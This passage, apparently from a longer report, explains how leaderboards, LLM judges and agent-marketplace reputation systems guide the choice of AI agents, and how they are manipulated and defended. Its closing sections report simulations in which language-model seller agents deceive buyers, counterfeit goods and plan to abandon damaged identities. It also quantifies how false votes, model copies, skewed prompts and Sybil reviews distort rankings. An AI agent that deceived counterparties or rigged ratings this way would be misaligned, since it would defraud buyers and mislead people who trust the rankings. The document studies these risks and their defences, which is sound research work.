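If every user votes for the agent that suits them better, A wins 60% of the votes and leads by 70 rating points, even though B brings more benefit on average. A vote counts the same whether the user slightly prefers an agent or needs it. The averages in the table also assume that a point of benefit is worth the same to every user, which votes can't test.

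Votes partly reflect how strongly people prefer an agent, because people who barely care tend to vote less consistently. Suppose 60% of users are readers who slightly prefer agent A to agent B, and 40% are spreadsheet users who can't do their work with A. If the readers choose A 70% of the time and the spreadsheet users choose it 5% of the time, A's share is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 44%, so B leads. A leads only if the readers choose it more than 80% of the time. Either agent can therefore rank first, depending on how consistently the readers vote, and neither ranking would show that 40% of users can't do their work with A.

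Giving each group its preferred agent would raise the average benefit to 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 9, or 7.8. A single ranking can't do this, but the prompt-specific rankings of Prompt-to-Leaderboard can if the spreadsheet users mention spreadsheets. If both groups type the same request, the router needs other information, such as the user's earlier requests or their answer to a question about the format.

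Separate rankings for different tasks solve part of the problem. Arena, for example, divided its web development ranking into categories after analysing more than 250,000 prompts. But people who ask for the same kind of work can still want different things from it.

A tie also doesn't show how good the two answers were. Counting it as half a win for each model pulls their ratings together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that a tie may mainly indicate that the question was easy and both models answered it well. In three sets of arena votes, leaving ratings unchanged after ties improved predictions of the outcomes by 1% to 3%. Users may also vote for a tie because both answers are bad, and an assembler should treat that very differently from a tie between two good answers.

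### Reward models in place of voters

A new model needs thousands of votes before its rating is stable. On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which provides a rating in less than an hour. It replaces the voters with a reward model that Arena trained on millions of past votes.

To rate a new model, AutoEval takes prompts and answers from real comparisons and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a fractional vote. If it gives the new answer 2.0 and the old one 1.5, the new model receives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62% of a vote. Arena combines these artificial votes with people's votes on the other models and calculates the ranking as usual.

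Arena tested AutoEval on models that came out after the reward model's training data ended in April. The rank correlation with the live ranking was above 0.98, but a correlation can be that high across a wide range of models even if close rivals are sometimes in the wrong order. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart, and every time when they were over 15 points apart. Only seven points separated the top two models on Arena's text ranking in November, so AutoEval would be a poor way to choose between them. It is better suited to shortlisting models from a large pool, a use that Arena suggests.

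A reward model that predicts votes well will also reproduce the voters' mistakes. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one, the model will favour the wrong answer too. In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues therefore test separately how well a model predicts human preferences and how well it identifies correct answers. The first test uses 16,038 pairs of answers with human preferences, and the second uses 81,760 answers that a program can check for correctness.

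People's preferences also change. Arena has to combine its many old votes with recent ones that better reflect what users now expect. An assembler that keeps selecting agents by an old reward model risks the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found.

### Language models as judges

An assembler without millions of votes can use a general-purpose language model to compare two answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a dominant approach in automated evaluation. Arena's own reward model predicted people's choices in Arena's data 8% to 10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5.

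The order of the answers can matter more to a judge than their quality. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 18 judges that had seen the same pairs of answers in both orders. One judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose the first answer more than 99% of the time.

The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the verdicts. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it also makes real differences in quality look smaller. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. If an unbiased judge would choose the better answer in another pair 73% of the time, the biased judge would choose it about 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second, an average of only about 60%.

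For answers of nearly equal quality, the judge's measured sensitivity falls by a factor of about

1 − D²

where D is the chance of choosing the first of two equally good answers minus the chance of choosing the second. In the example, D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the judge appears to have only 36% of its true sensitivity. An assembler that weights its judges by measured sensitivity might then discard one that recognises quality well but has a strong habit of choosing the first answer.

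OSCAR separates the quality of the answers from each judge's preference for the first position by estimating both together. On MT-Bench, an older test of chat models, adjusting for position moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 into first place and matched the ranking from human votes. It also improved predictions of new verdicts on all four datasets in the study. The method needs a record of which answer the judge saw first, so an assembler that stores only the winner can't apply it later.

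Language models used as judges may also favour their own answers. Arena found in September 2026 that models choose their own responses 70% more often than people do. At that rate, if people chose a model's answer in 40 of 100 comparisons, the model would choose it in 68. Some of this gap may come from judges' errors on hard problems rather than a preference for their own answers. A judge that can't solve a problem may approve its own wrong answer, but it might approve the same answer from another model too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) identifies a confounding factor in earlier experiments and estimates that dealing with it could reduce the measurement error by 89.6%.

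With either cause, if a GPT model judges an assembler's pool that includes GPT-based agents, those agents may get higher scores than their work deserves. A judge from a model family with no agents in the pool would remove the direct favouritism, but it could still approve mistakes it would have made itself.

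## How preference rankings are manipulated

Preference rankings can mislead a system that assembles agent teams even when the votes are honest, and people can also manipulate them. Someone who wants a particular model to rank higher can cast false votes, add other models to the comparison, or flood the site with prompts that suit that model. Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score.

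### Why a model's place depends on other models

A Bradley–Terry ranking behaves much like the Borda count, an old voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter places below it. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, give a proof for the case where every pair of models receives the same number of votes, s. At the best-fitting strengths, the wins that model j actually has equal the wins that the formula predicts:

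wins of j = s × Σₖ 1 / (1 + exp(−(θⱼ − θₖ))), summed over all other models k

When every pair of models receives the same number of votes, ranking by strength gives the same order as ranking by total wins, because a model with a higher strength has a higher predicted total of wins. A direct match between two models then counts no more toward their order than a match against any other model. On real sites, some pairs receive more votes than others, so the two rankings can differ.

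Suppose users compare three models, A, B and C, and cast 100 votes on each pair. B beats A by 52 to 48, A beats C by 70 to 30, and B beats C by 67 to 33.

| Situation | Wins of A | Wins of B | Wins of C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original votes | 118 | 119 | 63 | B |
| Two votes for B against C go to C instead | 118 | 117 | 65 | A |
| A copy of C joins, with the same results as C | 188 | 186 | 113 | A |

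In the second row, A takes first place because of two votes in matches that did not involve A. In the third row, no votes have changed, but the copy helps A because A beats C by a wider margin than B does, even though B beats A. The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent this pattern. If all results fitted the formula exactly, a copy could change the order only by chance.

Copies can also distort the predicted gap between two models without changing their order. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the Elo formula predicts that A will beat C only about 63% of the time. An assembler that weighs quality against price would then underestimate the benefit of paying for A instead of C.

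The result in the three-model example is artificially close, but real rankings can be just as close. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) studied 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. They estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two models and changed the most influential votes first. Reversing three votes, or deleting five, put a different model in first place. In a smaller set of 3,355 expert votes, changing the top model took 46 reversals.

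These are worst cases, because an outsider can't reverse other people's votes or choose which pair the site shows. Random changes barely affected the overall order. Putting the lower of two neighbouring models clearly ahead, with no overlap between their confidence intervals, took 13 times as many changes on average.

### The first studies of false votes

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so a dishonest voter must first work out which model wrote which answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models they tested. They then simulated adding false votes to about 1.7 million past votes.

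In the simulation, moving a model near the top by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 false votes. Lifting the fifth-place model to first took 3,127. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. The one in 129th place needed 381 false votes to rise four places.

These totals count only the votes cast when the chosen model appeared, which was rare. The attacker would have had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast the 3,127 votes. A limit on prompts per user is therefore a stronger defence than it seems from the number of votes.

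*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker need not wait for the chosen model to appear, because votes on its competitors also affect its place, as in the example with A, B and C. In a simulation where the attacker knew every model's identity, 20,000 false votes raised a model by about ten places when cast across all matches, and by about four when cast only in that model's own matches. Even a model that never appeared in the new matches rose five or six places. Min and colleagues say that a few hundred false votes can improve a model's place, but the ten-place rise took 20,000, equal to about 1% of all votes in the data.

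Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on defences. Arena already had bot protection, limits on use and checks for malicious users, and it discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. It was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to stop bots. When the study appeared in January 2025, Arena knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking.

A statistical test can flag a user whose votes differ from everyone else's, but attackers can look normal by voting in line with the public ranking on every model except the one they are targeting. Huang and colleagues found that publishing slightly altered scores would expose such attackers, because their votes would follow the altered order. However, larger alterations make the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

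Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted a clear prediction from past results. The strictest version of this filter reduced the promoted model's rise from about ten places to six or seven. Such a filter would also throw out honest votes for a model the ranking had underrated.

### Votes, copies and prompts compared

Fleisig and colleagues tested three kinds of manipulation on one public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. They calculated how far each model could rise if someone added up to 10,000 votes, or up to ten copies of another model.

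| Manipulation | Largest rise | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| False votes, with the ranking recalculated for every vote | 20 places | 23 models rose more than ten places and 8 reached the top five |
| False votes, chosen by a simple rule | 15 places | 21 models rose more than ten places and 15 reached the top five |
| Copies of another model | 15 places | Most rises were between one and seven places |
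| Prompts that suit the model | 15 places | Models began to rise after as few as 500 added prompts |
| Copies and prompts together | 45 places | 9 models rose more than ten places |

The simple rule was better at getting models into the top five than the method that needs much more computing, so the amount of computing required is no real protection against manipulation.

Adding copies of a competitor can raise a model's rank, as it did for model A in the example. Ten copies of one well-chosen competitor moved a model from 19th place to 4th. A milder form of this effect may occur without manipulation. When the researchers removed whole families of models from the data, some of the remaining models moved by up to four places relative to one another. Removing the same number of votes at random reproduced only part of this movement.

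Skewing the mix of prompts can distort a ranking even when every vote is honest. Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th when the researchers added Hungarian matches, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Voters did prefer these models' answers, but the overall ranking gave too much weight to one language. A site could notice a surge of Hungarian prompts, but a surge in prompts that share a trait such as creativity or mathematics is less conspicuous. When the researchers grouped prompts by such traits instead, the largest rise was still 14 places.

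The 45-place rise took a model from the bottom ten to the top ten. It was exceptional, since only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places under the combined manipulation. A model was generally easiest to move up when several others had slightly higher scores, because a small gain in points put it ahead of all of them.

Fleisig and colleagues did not experiment on the live site. They assumed that an added copy would get exactly the same results as the original, and that a dishonest voter would know which models were answering. In separate tests, they identified most open models with more than 80% precision, but OpenAI's models with only about 40% to 50%, compared with 25% for guessing. False votes might therefore work less well in practice than in the table, but adding copies and skewing prompts don't require identifying the models.

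The number of false votes needed to move a model up a ranking grows in proportion to the ranking's total votes. When the researchers varied the data from a quarter of its original size to double, the same percentage of false votes produced about the same rise. A gain of two or three places took false votes equal to less than 2% of the total, or 2,000 in their data. If the same proportion holds for Arena's text ranking, with its 9.2 million votes, such a gain could take up to about 180,000 false votes, which would be hard to hide. An assembler choosing a programming or search agent has good reason to use the specialised rankings for code and search, which have roughly as many votes as the data in the study.

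### What developers can do without false votes

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million Arena comparisons and found that some developers could test unreleased models privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. In the month before it released Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main site and another 16 on the image ranking. Google tested 10 private versions between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

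Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result, just as choosing the top scorer in a pool does. To measure this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Each score for the identical copies had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can easily explain a gap of 17 points. A developer with many versions can gain more from chance. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 20 points on average. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but they report about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Because these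 figures are inconsistent, their live experiment is better evidence.

Hays and colleagues point out that this luck disappears if the site discards the private votes and rates the released model only on new votes. The developer would still benefit from having found the version that voters like most.

Private tests also give developers Arena data they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. A developer with more Arena data can therefore raise a model's ranking without making it much better elsewhere.

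The high Arena score that Meta announced for Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, but Meta released a different version to the public. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. An assembler that chose the public version based on the announced score would have been using another model's rating.

Several researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* work at Cohere, which has models on Arena and felt that the site showed them too rarely. Arena disputed the study, replying that it invites all developers to submit models for testing and that a developer isn't treated unfairly just because a competitor submits more. Fleisig and colleagues describe the extent of the problems as debated. Opening private tests to everyone would make access fairer, but developers who can afford to build many versions would still have the most chances to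 get a high score.

A developer can gain from extra entries even if every model and score is public. Hays and colleagues show that submitting clones, or identical copies of one's own model, helps even when voters are honest and the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Each copy receives its own random set of votes, which gives the developer another chance to rank first by luck. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies, it has five of the 14 entries, and its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%.

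In simulations based on Arena's scores from 1 January 2026, a single extra copy raised some models by about eight places. The largest gains came in the categories for coding, expert questions and long conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. The main text ranking had more votes and changed much less. The models at the very top and bottom gained little because they had fewer close competitors to overtake.

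### How well the defences work

Each defence addresses only some kinds of manipulation. Verified accounts make false voting harder, because an attacker needs many real people or stolen identities. Fleisig and colleagues also recommend stopping users from viewing many comparisons without voting, which lets an attacker wait until their chosen model appears. Neither measure helps against copies or stops verified users from flooding the site with Hungarian prompts.

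To counter skewed prompts, a site can sort them into groups and give each group a fixed weight. Extra Hungarian prompts would then make the Hungarian result more precise without increasing its influence on the total. But someone has to choose the groups and weights. If every language counted equally, a model's Hungarian would matter as much as its English, which would suit few users. Fleisig and colleagues also propose a formula that automatically reduces the influence of clusters of similar prompts and answers, but they have not tested it.

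Their defence against copies of other models borrows from elections in the Pacific. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count, and voters and candidates there have exploited its weaknesses. Nauru uses a harmonic version, in which first place earns 1 point, second place 1/2 and third place 1/3, and the same tactics seem much less effective there. For model rankings, the researchers first order the models by their results in direct matches. They then multiply the wins of the model in place r by

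weight = (1 − β) + β / r

where β sets the strength of the correction. With β = 0.75, a win by the first-place model counts fully and a win by the tenth-place model counts about a third as much.

| β | Largest rise from added copies | Average of each model's best rise | Rank correlation with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary ranking) | 15 places | 2.74 places | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 0.974 |
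| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer to set the correction at β = 0.75, which nearly halves the largest rise but slightly increases the average rise. At full strength, the correction makes the average much worse. It can therefore prevent extreme jumps while still allowing small ones. The researchers tested it only against added copies.

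Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank to counter developers who clone their own models. Each developer must rank its own models in advance. If a model then scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, the site lowers the model's score to the lowest score among those ranked above it.

The two copies of Aya-Vision-8B show why this removes the benefit. Suppose the developer ranks the first copy above the second. If the first scores 1,069 and the second 1,052, both keep their scores and the developer's best is 1,069. If the scores are reversed, the second copy drops to 1,052, so the developer's best is 1,052. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the developer's best score is the same on average as with a single entry.

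In simulations, the rule removed nearly all the gains from cloning. It also made the ranking more accurate, even when developers made moderate errors in ranking their own models. But a developer could enter copies one after another, ranking each new copy above the earlier ones, until one scored well by chance. The rule would also do little against the copies that Fleisig and colleagues studied, because those help another model by losing to it, and their own scores don't matter.

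Some voting rules guarantee that adding near-duplicates of a candidate doesn't change the ranking. Lanctot and colleagues treat each test or match as a voter and compare nine rules, three of which have this guarantee: ranked pairs, the Schulze method and maximal lotteries. All three also put a candidate first if it beats every other candidate in direct matches. In the example with A, B and C, they would keep B first no matter how many copies of C joined. The two changed votes between B and C would not matter either.

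These rules still depend on honest votes and representative prompts. If three voters who preferred B falsely voted for A, B's lead of 52 to 48 would become a lead of 51 to 49 for A, and A would rank first under all three rules. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which can give several candidates a share of first place when they beat one another in a circle. This would suit an assembler that can divide its requests among several models. But the method uses only who beats whom and by how many votes, so it doesn't produce the strengths that a router needs to weigh quality against cost.

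Direct matches also need a lot of data. The 427 models on Arena's text ranking form 90,951 pairs, so 9.2 million votes average only about 100 per pair. A win rate based on 100 votes has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is too large to separate close competitors. Bradley–Terry produces steadier ratings from the same votes by combining results against many opponents, but this also lets unrelated matches affect a model's rank.

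### What a false rank does to an assembler

None of these studies tracked where assemblers send their requests, so the claim that a promoted model gets more traffic is an inference from how assemblers choose models. But the simplest assemblers always use the top-ranked model, so they will switch all their traffic when first place changes, even if only three votes caused the change.

When manipulation swaps two nearly tied models at the top of a ranking, users lose little, but one developer gains all the business and the other loses it. Users lose more when manipulation raises a much weaker model. An assembler that runs trials on the top five models would include the one that rose from 19th place to 4th and leave out a better one. The trials might show that the promoted model is weak, but the better one would still go untested.

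False votes can mislead a router that considers cost even when they don't change which model ranks first. In the earlier example of three models, Large costs 10 cents per request and has a score of 1.0, Medium costs 4 cents and has a score of 0.5, and Small costs 1 cent and has a score of 0. With a limit of 4 cents per request, the router always picks Medium and wins 50% of votes. If false votes raise Small's score to 0.6, a gain of about 104 rating points, the router will send two thirds of requests to Small and the rest to Large. The average cost is still 4 cents, but the true share of votes won falls to about 46%.

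The error may last if the assembler only rereads the public ranking. An assembler that checks the finished work might notice that Small is doing badly, but it would need many requests to detect the drop of four percentage points.

An assembler can also make small manipulations less profitable by treating models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied and choosing among them by price or by its own trials. A false lead of a few points would then no longer decide which model gets the work. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that moving a model clearly ahead of its neighbour takes many more changed votes than swapping their places.

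## Ratings and reputation in open agent marketplaces

Arena's operator can require logins, discard suspicious votes and correct the ranking. An open agent marketplace may have nobody in that role. Anyone can list an agent, any program can hire it, and anyone with an account can rate it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls such places open environments, where agents meet on public infrastructure without a central authority. An assembler that hires by rating there relies on reviews by strangers, and many of those reviews may come from one party posing as many independent users, which is called a Sybil attack.

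### An agent registry on a blockchain

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing and rating agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agent identities in blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October.

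The standard's identity registry gives each agent an ID number and a link to a registration file, which lists the agent's name, description and service addresses. The reputation registry stores reviews, each made up of a number and up to two tags naming what the number measures, such as "uptime" or "quality". The reviewer may link to proof of a payment or a finished task, but the registry neither requires nor checks it. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening a second account.

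To get an agent's score, a program requests the average of the agent's reviews from the registry and specifies which reviewers to count. According to the standard, counting every reviewer makes the score vulnerable to Sybil attacks. The standard leaves it to outside services to identify trustworthy reviewers.

### Who writes the reviews

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and review on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found 173,473 agents and about 155,000 reviews. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

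To find Sybil reviewers, the researchers traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account. When several reviewers had the same first funder, the researchers flagged them all as a suspected campaign. They then removed the flagged reviews and recalculated every agent's score.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Flagged share of reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
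| Flagged share of reviews | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with flagged reviews | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no other reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score after removal, for agents with both kinds of review | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

On Ethereum, flagged reviews mostly raised scores, and they were concentrated on the agents an assembler would consider hiring, those with a valid file and a listed service. Of the 253 rated agents in this group, 81% had flagged reviews. Removing those reviews left 61 agents with none. The other 144 affected agents also had unflagged reviews, and their median score fell by 15.9 points. Flagged reviews made up 61% of the group's reviews, compared with 41% for all rated agents, so attracting more reviews of every kind would not alone explain the concentration.

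On the other two blockchains, the flagged reviews look more like mass automation than promotion. One account on BNB Smart Chain funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 reviews, and nearly three quarters of these had a score of exactly 70.

The funding rule can flag honest reviewers and miss fake ones. It would treat two strangers who received their first coins from the same exchange as one person, unless the researchers recognised the exchange's account. It would miss an attacker who funds each account from a different source. Suppose an agent has six flagged reviews that average 95 and four others that average 70. Its displayed score is 85, and removing the flagged reviews lowers it by 15 points. If two of the flagged reviews, each scoring 95, came from honest customers, the correct score would be about 78, and the four fakes would have added only about 7 points. If instead all six flagged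 reviews were fake and so were two of the unflagged ones, each scoring 95, the two honest reviews would average 45, and all eight fakes would have added 40 points.

When reviews are this concentrated, wrongly flagging one group of reviewers can also greatly change the results. If the 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain were a legitimate automatic testing service, the flagged share of reviews there would drop from 96% to about 22%. Even then, an assembler would be wrong to treat their reviews as coming from 20 independent customers.

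### Why a simple average fails

Reviewers use different scales. On Ethereum, most reviews tagged "reachable" record a 1 for yes, while many other reviews give a score out of 100. An agent with a 1 for being reachable and a 100 for quality averages 50.5, even though both scores are the highest possible. Mixing scales makes the drop of 15.9 points harder to interpret, because removing a flagged 100 can lower an average even if the honest reviewers were just as satisfied.

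The registry also accepts absurdly large numbers, up to 10³⁸ in either direction. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, one more review can move the average to any target T if its value is

(n + 1)T − nm

The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. A single review of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

Limiting scores to 100 prevents this, but the attacker can submit several scores of 100 instead. Raising the average of an agent's n reviews from m to a target T takes n(T − m) / (100 − T) such scores, rounded up. An agent with ten reviews averaging 80 needs ten of them to reach 90. The median agent on each blockchain needs only one, which costs 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received 70 cents, 259 times the cost of the fake review.

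Using the median instead of the average would stop a few extreme reviews from deciding the score, but the median fails once more than half of an agent's reviews are fake. The study classed more than nine in ten reviews on Base as suspect.

Proof of payment doesn't help much either if nobody checks it. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the reviews that claimed such proof and the same share of those without it. Checking would expose invented payments, but a seller can still pay itself from a second account and lose only the transaction fee.

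### Trust that follows payments

A rating is harder to fake if it depends on payments to someone other than the seller. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a system that ignores reviews and gives each buyer its own ratings, based on the providers the buyer already pays. The system finds other customers of those providers, then looks at where else those customers spend money.

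Suppose the assembler for the heat-pump study has paid a search agent $4 and now needs an analyst. Two other customers, C and D, have both paid that search agent and the same analyst. Trust can flow from the assembler to the analyst along two paths, one through C and one through D, and the smallest payment on each path limits how much trust it can carry.

| Path | Payments along it | Narrowest link |
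|---|---|---|
| Assembler, search agent, C, analyst | $4, $8, $8 | $4 |
| Assembler, search agent, D, analyst | $4, $1, $1 | $1 |

Both paths share the assembler's $4 link, so the total flow, which is the analyst's basic rating, is 4. A second version gives each customer a separate copy of that link and adds the results, for a rating of 5. The third version, amplified flow, pools the two copies into one $8 link. C can then use most or all of it, and the rating is 8. Ramji and colleagues added these versions because the basic rating left 78% of buyers with a tie for first place.

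If a fraudulent analyst creates a thousand fake customers and each pays it $1,000, the money only circulates among the analyst's own accounts. None of the fake customers has paid the search agent, so no path connects them to the assembler, and the analyst's rating is zero. To beat a rating of 8, the analyst would need its fake customers to pay the search agent more than $8 in total, and it would not get that money back. Collaborative filtering, the usual similarity rule, counts the customers that two providers share. Under that rule, three fake customers making tiny payments to both the search agent and the fraudulent analyst would be enough to beat C and D, for about 10 cents in fees.

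Ramji and colleagues prove that, under all three versions, an attacker's rating can't exceed what it has paid to the buyer's existing providers. The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of those providers. A patient attacker could break this assumption by first running an honest search agent, then collecting the fake customers' payments itself. The proof also assumes that no honest customer has paid the attacker's provider. In practice, customers who paid for bad work would still strengthen that provider's rating, because a payment record doesn't show whether they were satisfied.

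To test the ratings, the researchers collected records of 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, made between 23 March and 26 August 2026 through x402, a standard that lets programs pay for web services automatically. The median payment was one cent. For 813 buyers who later paid a provider that was new to them, they checked whether each rule had ranked that provider first. They also calculated the cheapest way for a fake provider to rank first for all 813 buyers.

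| Rating rule | Next provider ranked first | Cost of taking first place | Share of the buyers' total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% |
| Customers in common (similarity rule) | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
| Basic flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11% |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10% |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20% |

Amplified flow predicted buyers' choices about as well as the similarity rule and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. A place in the top ten would cost $848 if agents were ranked by counting customers, although that method looks even safer than amplified flow in the table.

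The 20% figure is the cost of deceiving all 813 buyers at once, and deceiving just one can cost much less. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place in its ratings for $291, or 2.3% of that amount. A place in every buyer's top 25 costs $554 under amplified flow and $50 under the similarity rule, so an assembler that runs trials on a long shortlist gets less protection. The accuracy figures measure only how well the ratings predict which provider buyers chose next, and some of those choices may have been poor.

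### Capping what a buyer can lose

AgentValve uses the same principle to limit payments rather than rank providers. Each participant extends a certain amount of trust to others, and a buyer can pay a provider only if the paths between them have enough unused capacity. The system reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the work. A good report releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to provider, while a bad report permanently removes that capacity.

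If honest agents extend trust to a group of fraudsters through only two links, each worth $10, the honest agents can have at most $20 at risk at any moment. The fraudsters can add identities and trust one another without limit, but every payment from an honest buyer has to cross those two links. Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 fake identities. The amount at risk stayed constant, but it grew in proportion to the number of identities under two policies that simply added up positive feedback.

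The cap limits only the amount at risk at one time, so losses can add up. If a buyer doesn't notice the fraud before the reporting deadline, the system releases the capacity and the fraudster can use it again. If the buyer is fooled into giving a good report, the fraudster's capacity increases. The system therefore works best for services whose failures are quickly obvious. Invented sales figures in a market study, for example, may take longer to notice.

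Cost is another obstacle. Approving a simple payment on Ethereum costs roughly 4 to 21 cents, several times the median x402 payment.

### The price for newcomers

A new honest agent has no history, just like a new fake identity. In the heat-pump example, a newly listed analyst has a rating of zero, however good it is, until a customer of the search agent hires it. If D pays it $1, its rating rises to 1, still far below the established analyst's 8. A new buyer has paid nobody, so it has no path to any provider. Ramji and colleagues suggest starting with a list of approved providers, which brings back the central authority that an open marketplace was meant to avoid.

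AgentValve lets a new provider pay a non-refundable fee to receive an equal amount of trust from one of several participants that the system assumes to be honest. The fee makes fake identities expensive, but honest newcomers pay it too.

Sparse trust networks also block some legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from real Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 participants and 1,628 links. It could not carry 44 of 100 test payments along any combination of paths. Denser artificial networks carried nearly all payments when the system could split them over several paths, so the problem may ease as a market grows.

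Giving newcomers a good starting rating would help them find work, but it would also let a cheater escape a bad record by opening a new account. An assembler can instead reserve a few small, easily checked jobs for unrated agents, accepting some failures in order to find good agents.

### Sellers and buyers in simulated markets

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all of them language models. One dishonest party controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Whenever one of its identities fell below a 30% approval rate, it switched to a new one, which received the market's generous starting rating of 80%.

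The ratings still gave buyers useful information. Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings, while fraudulent sellers' ratings fell to between 40% and 50%. But Karten and colleagues found that buyers running on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 did not use this difference systematically. Fraudulent sellers took less than 5% of the revenue when they made up three of the twelve sellers, and 10% to 17% when they made up nine. Their share of revenue was much smaller than their share of sellers, partly because buyers turned down more offers, and trading fell from about ten bids per round to six. When half the sellers were fraudulent, instructing Gemini buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller rating cut the fraudulent sellers' share of revenue by about 30%.

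In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o sellers the goal of making a profit but no instruction to cheat. An honest sale earned $4 for a high-quality product and $1 for a low-quality one, while selling a low-quality product as high-quality earned $6. When questioned before they acted, all the sellers said they planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them, and 63% said they planned to abandon a damaged identity and return under a new one. These figures come from only five runs and measure stated plans, which the questions may have influenced. The sellers also cheated in practice, making an average of 46 counterfeit sales out of 357 per run.

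Lei and colleagues then let sellers back their claims with an $8 deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge a claim and would receive the deposit if the claim was false. A seller caught lying therefore lost $2 on the sale instead of earning $6. An honest sale earned $4, so lying was less profitable on average if buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims. Counterfeit sales fell to 14 out of 462. When the researchers told sellers that they were in a price war, deposits only reduced counterfeit sales from 10 per run to 8. Deposits also require someone to establish after the sale whether the claim was true, which is easier for a product's quality grade than for a five-year sales forecast.

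### Descriptions that win the job

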